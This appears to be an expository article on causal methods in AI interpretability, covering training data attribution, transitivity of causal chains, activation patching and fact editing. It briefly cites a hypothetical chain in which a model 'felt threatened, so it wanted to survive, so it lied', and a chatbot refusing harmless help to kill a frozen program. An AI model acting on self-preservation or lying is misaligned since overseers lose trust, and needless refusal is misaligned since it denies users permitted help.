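AI agents have a wider feedback loop, because actions such as searching, running code or sending messages change what they see next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) unrolls this loop for an agent that answers questions by searching repeatedly. It removes one of the ten documents returned at a search step, keeps the record of everything before that step, and reruns the agent from there. It repeats this for every document at every step, so a six-step search takes 60 reruns.

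*Bridge Evidence* attributes every later difference to the missing document. This is valid only if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly, or if the researchers average over enough reruns to separate the document's effect from chance. The agent's surroundings must be repeatable too. Researchers can restore a fixed collection of documents to its earlier state, but not a customer who has already read the agent's email.

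### Which training example was responsible?

Training is a loop because the weights determine the errors and the errors determine how the weights change. Unrolled, the weights after each step depend on the weights before it and on the examples used in that step. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at w₀, and each training example moves it halfway towards a number y. After three examples,

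w = 0.125w₀ + 0.125y₁ + 0.25y₂ + 0.5y₃

The last example has four times the influence of the first, but each example's influence averages 0.29 over all possible orders. Joshi and colleagues note that later data also has more influence in real training, and that researchers often confuse influence in one particular order with the average over orders. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes predicting how a newly trained model would behave on average from predicting how one particular model would have differed. For the second, it holds the randomness of training fixed so that only the data can change the result.

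Asking which training example caused a behaviour means asking what the model would have done if it had been trained without that example. The direct way to find out is to remove the example, train again and compare, but few researchers can afford this. *LoRIF* (2026) did it for 50 examples with the small language model GPT-2 and only 1,024 training sequences. It needed 2,550 training runs because it repeated everything with 50 random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

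Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much the seed matters. They trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, several times each, and compared the variance due to the seed with the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT. If λ is this ratio and R is the number of training runs per subset, then even a method that predicted the average result for every subset perfectly would have a correlation with the measured results of only

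1 / √(1 + λ/R)

For the image classifier, this value is 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Removing a single example usually changes a model much less than replacing a large part of its data, so chance is an even bigger problem when measuring the effect of one example.

Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect without retraining. Unrolled differentiation follows a slight change in an example's weight through every training step, which in the one-weight model gives the coefficients above. It takes a lot of computation for long training runs. Influence functions take less, and use only the shape of the error around the final weights. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, prove that under certain conditions unrolled differentiation converges to influence functions as training goes on, apart from changes in directions where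 the error is flat.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also propose treating each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and defining an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is missing. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, so this second point was the most influential when measured by the distribution as a whole.

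Earlier researchers found that influence functions poorly predict the effect of removing a single training example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that such tests are "not broken, just noisy", because the true effect is tiny and takes many runs to detect. Using their approach, one might find that 60 per cent of training runs produce a model that refuses a certain request, and that 55 per cent would do so without a certain example. This is a clear causal claim about the training procedure, but it does not establish whether the one model a company released would have behaved differently without that example.

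The problem gets harder when a model generates some of its own training data, as in reinforcement learning, where it tries things and learns from the results. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows that we can then measure a training example's effect either by replaying the recorded data or by letting the model collect new data, and that the two methods can give effects of opposite sign. Suppose a diner rates a restaurant 0, adds 1 after a good meal and subtracts 3 after a bad one, and returns only if the rating is above 0. A good meal followed by a bad one leaves the rating at −2. If we replay both meals but the diner learns nothing from the first, the rating ends at −3, so the first meal raised it by 1. If we instead let the diner decide whether to return, the rating stays at 0 because there is no second meal, so the first meal lowered it by 2.

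### Loops that come from the description

A loop can also appear in an explanation of a process that has none. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, a simple method for sorting a list. It goes through the list from left to right, swapping neighbouring numbers if the larger one comes first, and repeats this until a pass makes no swaps.

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
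| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The detailed causal model has a variable for every comparison, every number moving along the list, and every entry in the table. All its arrows point forwards in time, so it has no loops. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to simplify it in stages. They first leave out the comparisons and the moving numbers, so that each row depends directly on the row above. This simpler model still has no loops.

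They then merge everything below the input in each column into one variable. "First place" now stands for the whole history 2, 1, 1 and so on, and "second place" for 1, 2, 2 and so on. Pass 2 swaps the 2 and the 1, so each variable influences the other. The merged model therefore has arrows in both directions, although no step of the procedure affected an earlier one.

The sorted lists are the equilibria of this process, because another pass leaves them unchanged. For a list of two numbers, the conditions are

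x₁ = min(x₁, x₂)

x₂ = max(x₁, x₂)

and any pair in ascending order satisfies them. These conditions alone do not tell us why this input produced 1, 2, 3 and not 5, 6, 7. As with the baker and the butcher, we also need the starting point. In the last stage, Geiger and colleagues replace each history with the value it settles on, which leaves a model that simply turns an unsorted list into a sorted one.

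Merging the columns also makes interventions ambiguous. When a single variable stands for the whole column, "set the first entry to 5" could mean changing it once or resetting it after every pass. If we change it once, after pass 1, the list becomes 5, 1, 3 and the next pass sorts it into 1, 3, 5. If we reset it to 5 after every pass, the list ends up as 5, 5, 5, because each pass moves a 5 to the right and we then add another.

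Suppose a representation of harm in layer 5 of a network affects a tendency to refuse in layer 8, which in turn affects a representation of harm in layer 12. A researcher who merges the two harm representations into "the model's assessment of harm" will find that harm and refusal cause each other, even though the forward pass has no loops. Labelling each variable with its layer removes the loop and makes clear which activation an experiment should change.

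## When does a long causal chain stop being testable?

Labelling every variable with its layer and token position turns a loop into a chain, but the chain can be very long. An explanation of one refusal might run from a word in the prompt through a dozen activations to the token "Sorry". Explanations of a model's character are longer, running from a kind of training text to a "belief", then to a "motive", and then to an action. One argument holds that such chains eventually become metaphors, because "led to" no longer refers to anything an experiment could contradict, and that they then persuade only because each step sounds natural. The argument has four separate premises: doubt accumulates with each link, influence fades along the chain, other routes can cancel that influence, and there are too many routes to check.

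### Doubt and influence multiply

If a chain has ten independent links and each is 90 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the links all rest on the same method, they may be right or wrong together, and the chance can be as high as 90 per cent. It can also be as low as zero, if each link fails in a different tenth of the possible cases. Even if a link fails, the first event may still affect the last by some other route.

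The effects along a causal chain also multiply. Suppose that raising each variable by one standard deviation, a measure of its typical spread, raises the next by half a standard deviation. Over five such links, raising the first variable by one standard deviation raises the last by only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, of a standard deviation. By the usual statistical standards, a survey needs about 29 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 8,000 for a correlation of 0.03.

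This premise is weaker for neural networks. A forward pass gives the same result every time, so researchers can measure a 3 per cent effect on a given prompt as easily as a 50 per cent one. Influence also doesn't have to fade along the chain. If each of five links multiplies a change by 1.5, the final change is about 7.6 times the original.

### Trillions of paths

In a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, a signal at each layer can go through one of the heads or skip them all by staying in the residual stream. That gives 13 options per layer, and 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, paths through the attention heads alone. Testing them all at a million per second would take about nine months. If a signal can also go through or skip the MLP in each layer, the number of paths rises to about 10¹⁷.

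Most of these paths may hardly matter. Suppose that each head passes on 1 per cent of the signal it reads and that all the contributions add up. A path through three heads then carries only a millionth of the original signal, but there are many such paths. Adding them up by length gives the following shares:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths | Share of total influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% |
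| 1 | 144 | 37% |
| 2 | 9,504 | 24% |
| 3 | 380,160 | 10% |
| 4 or more | about 23 trillion | 3% |

In this example, a researcher could ignore nearly all the paths and lose only 3 per cent of the influence. But if each head passed on 10 per cent of the signal, paths with three heads or fewer would carry only 4 per cent of the total. So we can't judge from the number of paths whether long chains matter in a particular network. That depends on the strengths and signs of the links, since real contributions with opposite signs can cancel out.

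### When a cause of a cause is not a cause

A relation is transitive if it carries over along a chain. For example, if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. David Lewis defined causation as transitive, counting C as a cause of E whenever a chain of counterfactual dependence connects them. Hitchcock (2001) argues against this in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, using two examples from other philosophers.

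In one example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and he would not have survived if he had not ducked. Yet the boulder did not cause him to survive. In another, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on his right hand, so he pushes the button that sets off a bomb with his left. The bite caused him to push the button with his left hand, and the push caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

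Hitchcock writes both stories as equations and finds that transitivity fails in them for different reasons. The boulder affects the hiker's survival by two routes that cancel, since it both endangers him and makes him duck. The bite has only one route to the explosion. It changes which hand pushes the button, and the explosion depends only on whether some hand does.

Two small networks show how each kind of failure can arise among neurons. In both, A is 1 in the ordinary run.

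Cancelling network: M = A, Y = 3 + M − A

Saturated network: M = 1 + A, Y = the smaller of M and 1

| Experiment | Cancelling network | Saturated network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | M = 1, Y = 3 | M = 2, Y = 1 |
| Set A to 0, let M recompute | M = 0, Y = 3 | M = 1, Y = 1 |
| Keep A at 1, set M to 0 | M = 0, Y = 2 | M = 0, Y = 0 |
| Set A to 0, hold M at its ordinary value | M = 1, Y = 4 | M = 2, Y = 1 |

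In both networks, A changes M and M can change Y, but A has no total effect on Y. They differ in the last row. Hitchcock tests a route by changing the cause while holding the variables on all other routes at their actual values. If the effect changes, the route is active, and one active route is enough for something to count as a cause. By this test, A is a cause of Y in the cancelling network, because its direct route is active, but not in the saturated network.

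These verdicts depend on which possibilities the model includes. Hitchcock points out that if the dog might have mauled the terrorist too badly for him to push any button, we might well say that the milder bite caused the explosion. Likewise, if the model allows A in the saturated network to fall to −1, that change would reduce M to 0, and Y would also fall to 0.

Adding a variable can also change whether the boulder's fall counts as a cause of the hiker's survival. Hitchcock considers a variable for whether the boulder is one metre from the hiker's head, and holds the boulder at that position while supposing that it never fell. The hiker then has no warning, doesn't duck and dies, so the fall now seems to have saved his life. Hitchcock leaves this variable out because a boulder that appears from nowhere is too far-fetched to take seriously. Network researchers routinely create such situations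 when they hold one activation at a value that the rest of the run would not have produced. They can't rely on common sense to exclude far-fetched cases, so they have to state which combinations of values their claim covers.

### Graphs built from pairwise tests

Researchers often test pairs of components, draw an arrow wherever one affects the other, and join the arrows into a graph. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, so a path through such a graph doesn't establish that the first component affects the last.

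Mueller's argument uses two conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which together guarantee that if B depends on A and C depends on B, then C depends on A. The first is that for each value of B, some value of A can produce it. The second is that B lies on every path from A to C. Neither condition is likely to hold in a neural network, because many other neurons help determine B, and the number of paths that avoid B grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and C. Mueller makes an exception for bottlenecks, through which all of A's influence has to pass. An example is the whole residual stream at the end of a layer, but it is hard to interpret.

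The argument shows only that dependence is not guaranteed to carry over, and it may still do so in most cases. Halpern's two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so C may depend on A without them. A bottleneck alone does not guarantee dependence. In the saturated network, M lies on the only path from A to Y, but Y doesn't depend on A. Similarly, a head could write to a part of the residual stream that no later component reads. The head would change the stream, and other changes to the stream would change the output, but the head would not affect it.

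Effects in networks usually vary in degree, so exact zeros are rare. Mueller replies that the difficulty remains, because A can strongly affect B and B can strongly affect the output, while A barely affects the output.

Averaging over prompts can cause the same failure. Suppose a researcher tests 50 questions and 50 commands. Raising A by one unit raises M by two units on questions but has no effect on M on commands, so the average effect is one unit. Raising M by one unit raises Y by two units on commands but has no effect on Y on questions, so this effect also averages one unit. A researcher who multiplies the two averages would predict that raising A by one unit raises Y by one unit, but raising A doesn't raise Y on any of the prompts.

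von Sydow, Hagmayer and Meder (2016), in *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains*, give the general rule that probabilistic links are guaranteed to be transitive only if the Markov condition holds. In a chain, this means that once we know the middle variable, the first tells us nothing more about the last. When it holds and each variable has just two values, the effects multiply exactly:

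P(C given A) − P(C given not A) = [P(B given A) − P(B given not A)] × [P(C given B) − P(C given not B)]

With questions and commands, the condition fails because the type of prompt changes both links. The saturated network satisfies the condition, but the formula doesn't apply to it because M takes more than two values.

Mueller recommends reading each arrow as a claim about two neighbouring components only, and staying agnostic about components that no arrow joins directly. An alternative is to keep only the components that change the output, but this can leave out the steps that explain how a network builds up an idea. Samuel Marks and colleagues mapped how a small language model, Pythia 70M, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. Their map was made of features, which are patterns of activation chosen to be easier to interpret than single neurons. The map included a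 feature in layer 3 for "the next item in a sequence", with no arrows leading into it.

Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. He found features in the first layer that respond to particular numbers. These feed into features for sequences of numbers in any order, which feed into features for increasing sequences. He also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the texts used in the search more than how the model counts. Including every local link would soon make the graph too large to understand, so Mueller suggests testing on more varied texts and prioritizing the links that most simplify the explanation.

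### Does causation fade with distance?

The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that causation itself "peters out", growing weaker as the chain of events gets longer. Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may have been necessary for a merchant to lose business today, but a recent breach of contract is a much better candidate for the cause. Moore thinks this weakening helps explain why courts don't trace responsibility back indefinitely.

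Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, objects that nobody can count the events in a causal chain. A wedding includes vows and hymns, the vows consist of words, and there is no obvious place to stop dividing. She also finds no consistent rate at which causal influence fades. Moore discusses a streetcar driver who speeds early in his journey and so reaches a spot just as a tree falls and injures a passenger. On Moore's theory, the influence of the speeding has faded too much for the driver to be legally responsible. Yet a tribunal in New Zealand hears claims about harm from government policies that go back as far as 1840.

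The steps in a causal chain are easier to count in a transformer because each layer is a natural step. The count would still be a poor measure of influence, since layer 1 can affect layer 30 directly.

Broadbent (2010), in *Causes of causes*, also denies that causation is transitive, but he explains our doubts about long chains without supposing that causation fades along them. He proposes that C causes E only if C would not have happened had E not happened. Suppose a power cut starts a hospital's generator, which keeps the lights on. If the lights had been off, it would probably have been because the generator was broken, and the power cut would still have happened. By this test, the power cut did not cause the lights to be on.

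In Broadbent's account, this condition carries over from the first event to the last if it holds at every link and each event would not have happened without the one before it. The longer the chain, the easier it is to suspect that some event in the middle would have happened anyway. The proverb "For want of a nail" is persuasive because it removes this suspicion. Each line presents one loss as the reason for the next, from the nail to the shoe, the horse, the rider, the battle and finally the kingdom.

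Researchers can't test Broadbent's condition directly by intervening, because changing a network's output doesn't change the earlier activations. But they can test whether each step depends on the one before, and look for other components that could have produced that step. In a network, the suspicion Broadbent describes is therefore a reason to run more experiments.

### Chains that sound familiar

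People judge causal chains partly by whether they recognise them. In an experiment that Johnson and Ahn published in 2015 and describe in *Causal Mechanisms* (2017), people read short chains of everyday events and rated how much A caused B, B caused C, and A caused C. A preliminary experiment had identified which chains people treat as a single familiar pattern, or schema.

One chain that fits a schema was "Carl studied, learned the material, and got a perfect score on the test". Participants agreed with both links and also agreed that studying caused the perfect score. In another chain, Brad drank a glass of wine, fell asleep and had a dream. Participants accepted both links but denied that the wine caused the dream. Weak links can't explain the difference, because Johnson and Ahn had matched the two kinds of chain for link strength. They also checked that the Markov condition held for the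 chains that participants rejected.

When events are unfamiliar, people seem readier to conclude that the first event in a chain causes the last. Johnson and Ahn cite research in which participants learned that A was connected to B and B to C, then inferred a connection between A and C. They suggest that people look for a story when they know the subject and combine the links by rule when they don't.

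Whether people call the first factor in a chain a cause also depends on the kind of step in the middle. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, showed 139 people data about ten pupils whose gender predicted their grades in a sports class. Participants rated how appropriate it was to call gender "crucial" for the grades, then rated it again after learning why the grades differed. One group learned that one gender was more muscular or agile, and the other that the teacher liked one gender better. The rating fell more in the group that heard about the teacher, although both groups had similar impressions of the probabilities. A second experiment suggested that people discount the original cause in favour of a person's deliberate action only when that action violates a norm.

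If readers judge explanations of AI models in the same way, a chain's labels may persuade them more than the evidence does. "It felt threatened, so it wanted to survive, so it lied" follows a familiar human pattern. The same chain would seem much less obvious if its variables were labelled by layer and direction. *Causal Explanations Considered Harmful* describes a similar danger in political debates, where every inference from A to Z seems sound but the argument leaves out the feedback loops.

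### Across many levels

Petter Holme warns in *The twilight of fantastical science* (2023) about theories that jump several levels of description at once, such as quantum theories of mind, or the biological determinism that linked genes to the fate of nations and supported scientific racism. Science has done well by explaining organs in terms of tissues, tissues in terms of cells, and cells in terms of molecules. If we can explain A by B, B by C and C by D, Holme thinks it is fine that we can't explain A by D. For example, nobody needs chemistry to explain political economy. He thinks scientists hold theories that jump levels to a lower standard because such theories are exciting.

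Holme says such theories need exceptionally careful validation, but he doesn't conclude that they are false. He also says science has a duty to find long, hidden causal chains if they exist. Asked to name one that became mainstream science, he tentatively offers an old example, the germ theory of disease.

Germ theory connects organisms too small to see with epidemics that kill thousands of people. Investigators could still test it by identifying an organism, removing it from the drinking water and counting the cases of disease. Many explanations of AI models also cross levels, from training text to weights to activations to something like a belief, and they too need evidence from changing a suspected cause and measuring the effect.

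Length alone is therefore not a defect, contrary to the argument from metaphor. A long chain is testable if every variable is defined well enough to measure, every link has an intervention that could show it to be wrong, and researchers also measure the effect of the first variable on the last. This last measurement answers much of the argument because it can show that the first variable affects the last, however uncertain the individual links are and however many paths there may be.

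Changing the first variable in a chain may affect the last through another route, so an end-to-end effect doesn't show that the proposed chain produces it. To check this, researchers can change the first variable while holding a middle one at its old value. If the last variable changes as much as before, the effect does not need that middle step. Finding no end-to-end effect doesn't refute the individual links, because effects along two routes may cancel out.

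### Making a vague chain testable

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a frozen program, and someone says this is because the word "kill" alarms the model, alarm makes it cautious, and caution makes it refuse. No response from the model could count against this explanation as it stands, because we would judge whether the model was alarmed only by whether it refused.

A testable version needs four variables:

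- W is the word in the prompt, either "kill" or "stop", with everything else the same.
- H is how far the activations in layer 10, at the end of the request, point in a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests.
- R is how far the activations in layer 18, just before the answer, point in a direction that produces refusals.
- Y is the logarithm of the probability of "Sorry" divided by the probability of "Sure".

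Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, so it is reasonable to measure H and R as two variables. Each part of the explanation now has an experiment that could contradict it.

| Claim | Experiment | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The word raises H | Replace "stop" with "kill" | H does not rise |
| H raises R | Keep "stop", but set H to its value in the "kill" run | R does not rise |
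| R raises Y | Keep "stop", but set R to its value in the "kill" run | Y does not rise |
| The word raises Y | Replace "stop" with "kill" and let everything recompute | Y does not rise |
| The effect runs through H | Replace "stop" with "kill", but hold H at its "stop" value | Y rises as much as before |

The researchers should use many pairs of prompts, different from those they used to find the two directions, and look at individual pairs as well as averages. Suppose all three links pass and "kill" raises Y by 2.0 on average, but setting H to its "kill" value raises Y by only 0.3. With H held at its "stop" value, the word still raises Y by 1.7. The proposed chain would then be real but account for only about 15 per cent of the effect. Later heads might be attending directly to the word "kill", and a developer who wanted fewer needless refusals would do better to look for that route than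 to edit H.

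## What does activation patching measure?

Copying H from the "kill" run into the "stop" run is an example of activation patching, the standard way to test which parts of a network matter to an output. It measures how much of the difference in output between two runs disappears when an experimenter copies one activation from one run into the other. It does not measure what that part of the network does in general.

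### Three runs and a score

Researchers begin with two prompts that are alike except for a detail that changes the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a language model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". They call the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, although there is nothing wrong with the second. The experiment takes three forward passes:

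1. Run the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of the layer 10 MLP at the last token of the landmark's name, with its stored value from the clean run. Let everything after it recompute.

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

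A common score is the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is the same kind of measure as Y in the frozen-program example. Researchers then express the effect of the patch as a share of the gap between the two ordinary runs:

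share recovered = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The share recovered is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 60 per cent. "Paris" is 20 times as likely as "Rome" in the clean run, about a seventh as likely in the corrupted run, and nearly 3 times as likely in the patched run. A component that pushes towards the wrong answer gets a negative score.

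The 60 per cent can't be credited to the MLP alone, because its stored value depends on everything that earlier layers computed from the words "Eiffel Tower". In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer always recovers 100 per cent, but doesn't show where the network computed the answer. For the same reason, the scores of different components need not add up to 100 per cent. Researchers therefore repeat the third run for many layers, heads and positions to see where in the network the score rises.

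### Patching as mediation analysis

Activation patching comes from mediation analysis, which Pearl applied to drugs and aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* uses the prompt "The nurse said that", after which a version of GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises this ratio to 13.1. To measure how much of the change passes through a particular neuron, the experimenter keeps "nurse" in the prompt but sets the neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man". The resulting change in this ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. Running the "man" prompt with the neuron held at its "nurse" value gives the direct effect.

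The same paper patched the attention heads of the smallest standard GPT-2, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and changing "she" to "he". Patching 10 well-chosen heads had as much effect as patching all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so contributions with opposite signs may have cancelled when all the heads were patched together.

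### Enough to restore, or needed to maintain?

Researchers can copy activations in either direction. In denoising, they copy a clean activation into the corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. In noising, they copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the behaviour needs the clean value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use two logic gates to show why the two tests are not mirror images of each other.

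Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run, and C is the output. An AND gate sets C to 1 only if A and B are both 1, while an OR gate sets C to 1 if at least one of them is 1.

| Gate | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0, so A seems not to matter | C falls to 0, so A seems essential |
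| C = A OR B | C rises to 1, so A seems to be enough | C stays at 1, so A seems not to matter |

For each gate, patching A changes C in one direction but not in the other. If C were the sum of A and B, the effect would be the same size in both directions, because A would make the same difference whatever the value of B. In real networks, a head that works only on what an earlier head supplies behaves like part of an AND gate, while backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables another head, behave like part of an OR gate.

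A failed patch is therefore weak evidence on its own. In the AND gate, A carries information that the output needs, but changing A has no effect unless B changes as well. The gate is a counterexample to a claim in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such methods for non-experts, which says that if denoising leaves the output unchanged, the network encoded the relevant information elsewhere.

A successful patch can also miss part of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, denoising picks out only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects what the head copied. Noising picks out the head, the neuron and the representations of both words.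 Neither result shows which component feeds which. Path patching, a variant that changes only what one component passes to another, can test this.

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) patched in both directions to study how language models read misleading code. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which they changed either the code or a cue such as a comment so that the two disagreed, for example by replacing "even" with "odd". They asked four models with seven to eight billion parameters what each program would output. Patching the residual stream had the most effect at the changed words in early layers, a few tokens further on in middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. This traces where the decisive information was at each stage, but it doesn't identify the attention heads that moved it, because the residual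 stream contains the output of every earlier component.

### Choices that change the answer

An experimenter can replace a component's activation with several different values, and the measured effect depends on which one they choose. For example, a neuron might add its activation directly to the logit of "Paris", with an activation of 12 for the Eiffel Tower, 9 for the Colosseum and 10 on average over many landmarks. Setting the Eiffel Tower activation to zero lowers the logit by 12, but most of that is a constant that the neuron adds for every landmark. Setting it to the average lowers the logit by 2, and copying the Colosseum value lowers it by 3. The average can also be a value that never occurs. If a neuron is −1 on half of all prompts and 1 on the other half, its average is 0, and setting it to 0 puts the network in a state that no prompt produces. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend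 using values from a second prompt, because the experimenter then controls exactly what changes.

Some researchers make the corrupted run by adding random noise to the numerical codes of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping one landmark for another in GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. With noise, the MLP layers showed a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak hardly stood out, and the noise peak was two to five times as high. On some arithmetic tasks, however, swapping gave clearer results, so noise does not always exaggerate.

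Results on a second task suggest why the two methods differ. The smallest standard GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". It uses three "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. On ordinary sentences, these heads give "Mary" 58 per cent of their attention on average. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads then attend to "John" in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention, with 26 per cent on "Mary" and 21 per cent on "John". When Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads, they recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. They take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information.

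Which words are changed matters just as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, nearly all of their techniques detected all three. A patch can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" reveals components that respond to the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation reveals those that respond to the language. Neither comparison would reveal a component that recognises any question about a place.

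The score can also hide or exaggerate effects. Suppose only two answers are possible and a component adds 2 to the logit difference. If the difference goes from −1 to 1, the probability of the right answer rises from 27 to 73 per cent. If it goes from −6 to −4, the same increase raises the probability only from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent. Probability is especially poor at detecting components that hurt performance. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted run gave the original answer a probability of only 3 per cent, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. A head known to suppress the right name fell short of the detection threshold when they used probability, but they could detect it with the logit difference.

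The logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run favours the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the network may lower the wrong answer's logit, which increases the difference and looks like a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

Researchers sometimes patch several neighbouring layers at once because patching a single layer has little effect. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers produced peak effects 1.4, 1.75 and 1.6 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers individually. The layers may work together like the inputs of an AND gate, so a peak labelled "layer 15" applies to the whole window.

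### Where does a network keep its facts?

The best-known use of patching is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored activations from the run without noise. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token of the name raised the probability by 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

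Meng and colleagues also restored an early residual stream value while keeping the later MLP outputs at the same token corrupted. For the lowest layers, the restored value then lost its effect. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead caused no similar loss, which is good evidence that the effect ran through the MLPs. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network look up facts about the subject, and that later attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

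ROME, a method of editing facts, treats part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. A list of activations k identifies the subject, and a matrix of weights W turns it into the information to retrieve, v = Wk. ROME makes a small change to W so that the same k produces a different v, which leads the network to place the Space Needle in Paris, for example. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time.

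Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that editing a fact also worked in layers where patching had little effect. A successful edit at the traced location therefore does not confirm, as it had seemed to, that the location holds the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly, and compared each fact's patching effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

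Edits scored above 96 per cent on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for patching to explain. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably came from edits failing at the last one. Still, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, other editing methods, and tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these, patching explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

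The two papers are compatible because they tested different interventions. Meng and colleagues showed that activations at one site carry enough information to restore much of the answer, but an edit can succeed without changing that site. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". Changing layer 6 so that it adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" can make the model answer "Paris", even if layer 15 still adds 3 to "Seattle". Hase and colleagues similarly propose that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. Patching did help to choose which token to edit, since edits work better on average at the last token of the subject's name.

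Later work mostly supports choosing the layer by trying edits. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared layers chosen by patching with the single layer that gave the best average result. On one set of facts, accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 0.69 with patching and 0.83 with the best fixed layer, and in the newer Gemma3-12B it was 0.68 and 0.85. The comparison favours the fixed layer somewhat, because they picked it using the same facts on which they measured accuracy, but they also found that a layer picked on one dataset works well on others. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), however, found that in models that process speech, locations with larger patching effects also gave better edits. It compared a small number of layers and word positions, which is a much coarser test than comparing individual facts.

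The location that Meng and colleagues found also appears in other networks. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found it in models that fill in blanked-out words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by direct measurement. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, report that attention in the earliest layers matters more than the MLPs in models based on Qwen. Park and Jo also found that early attention contributed in a Qwen model, but less than the MLPs did.

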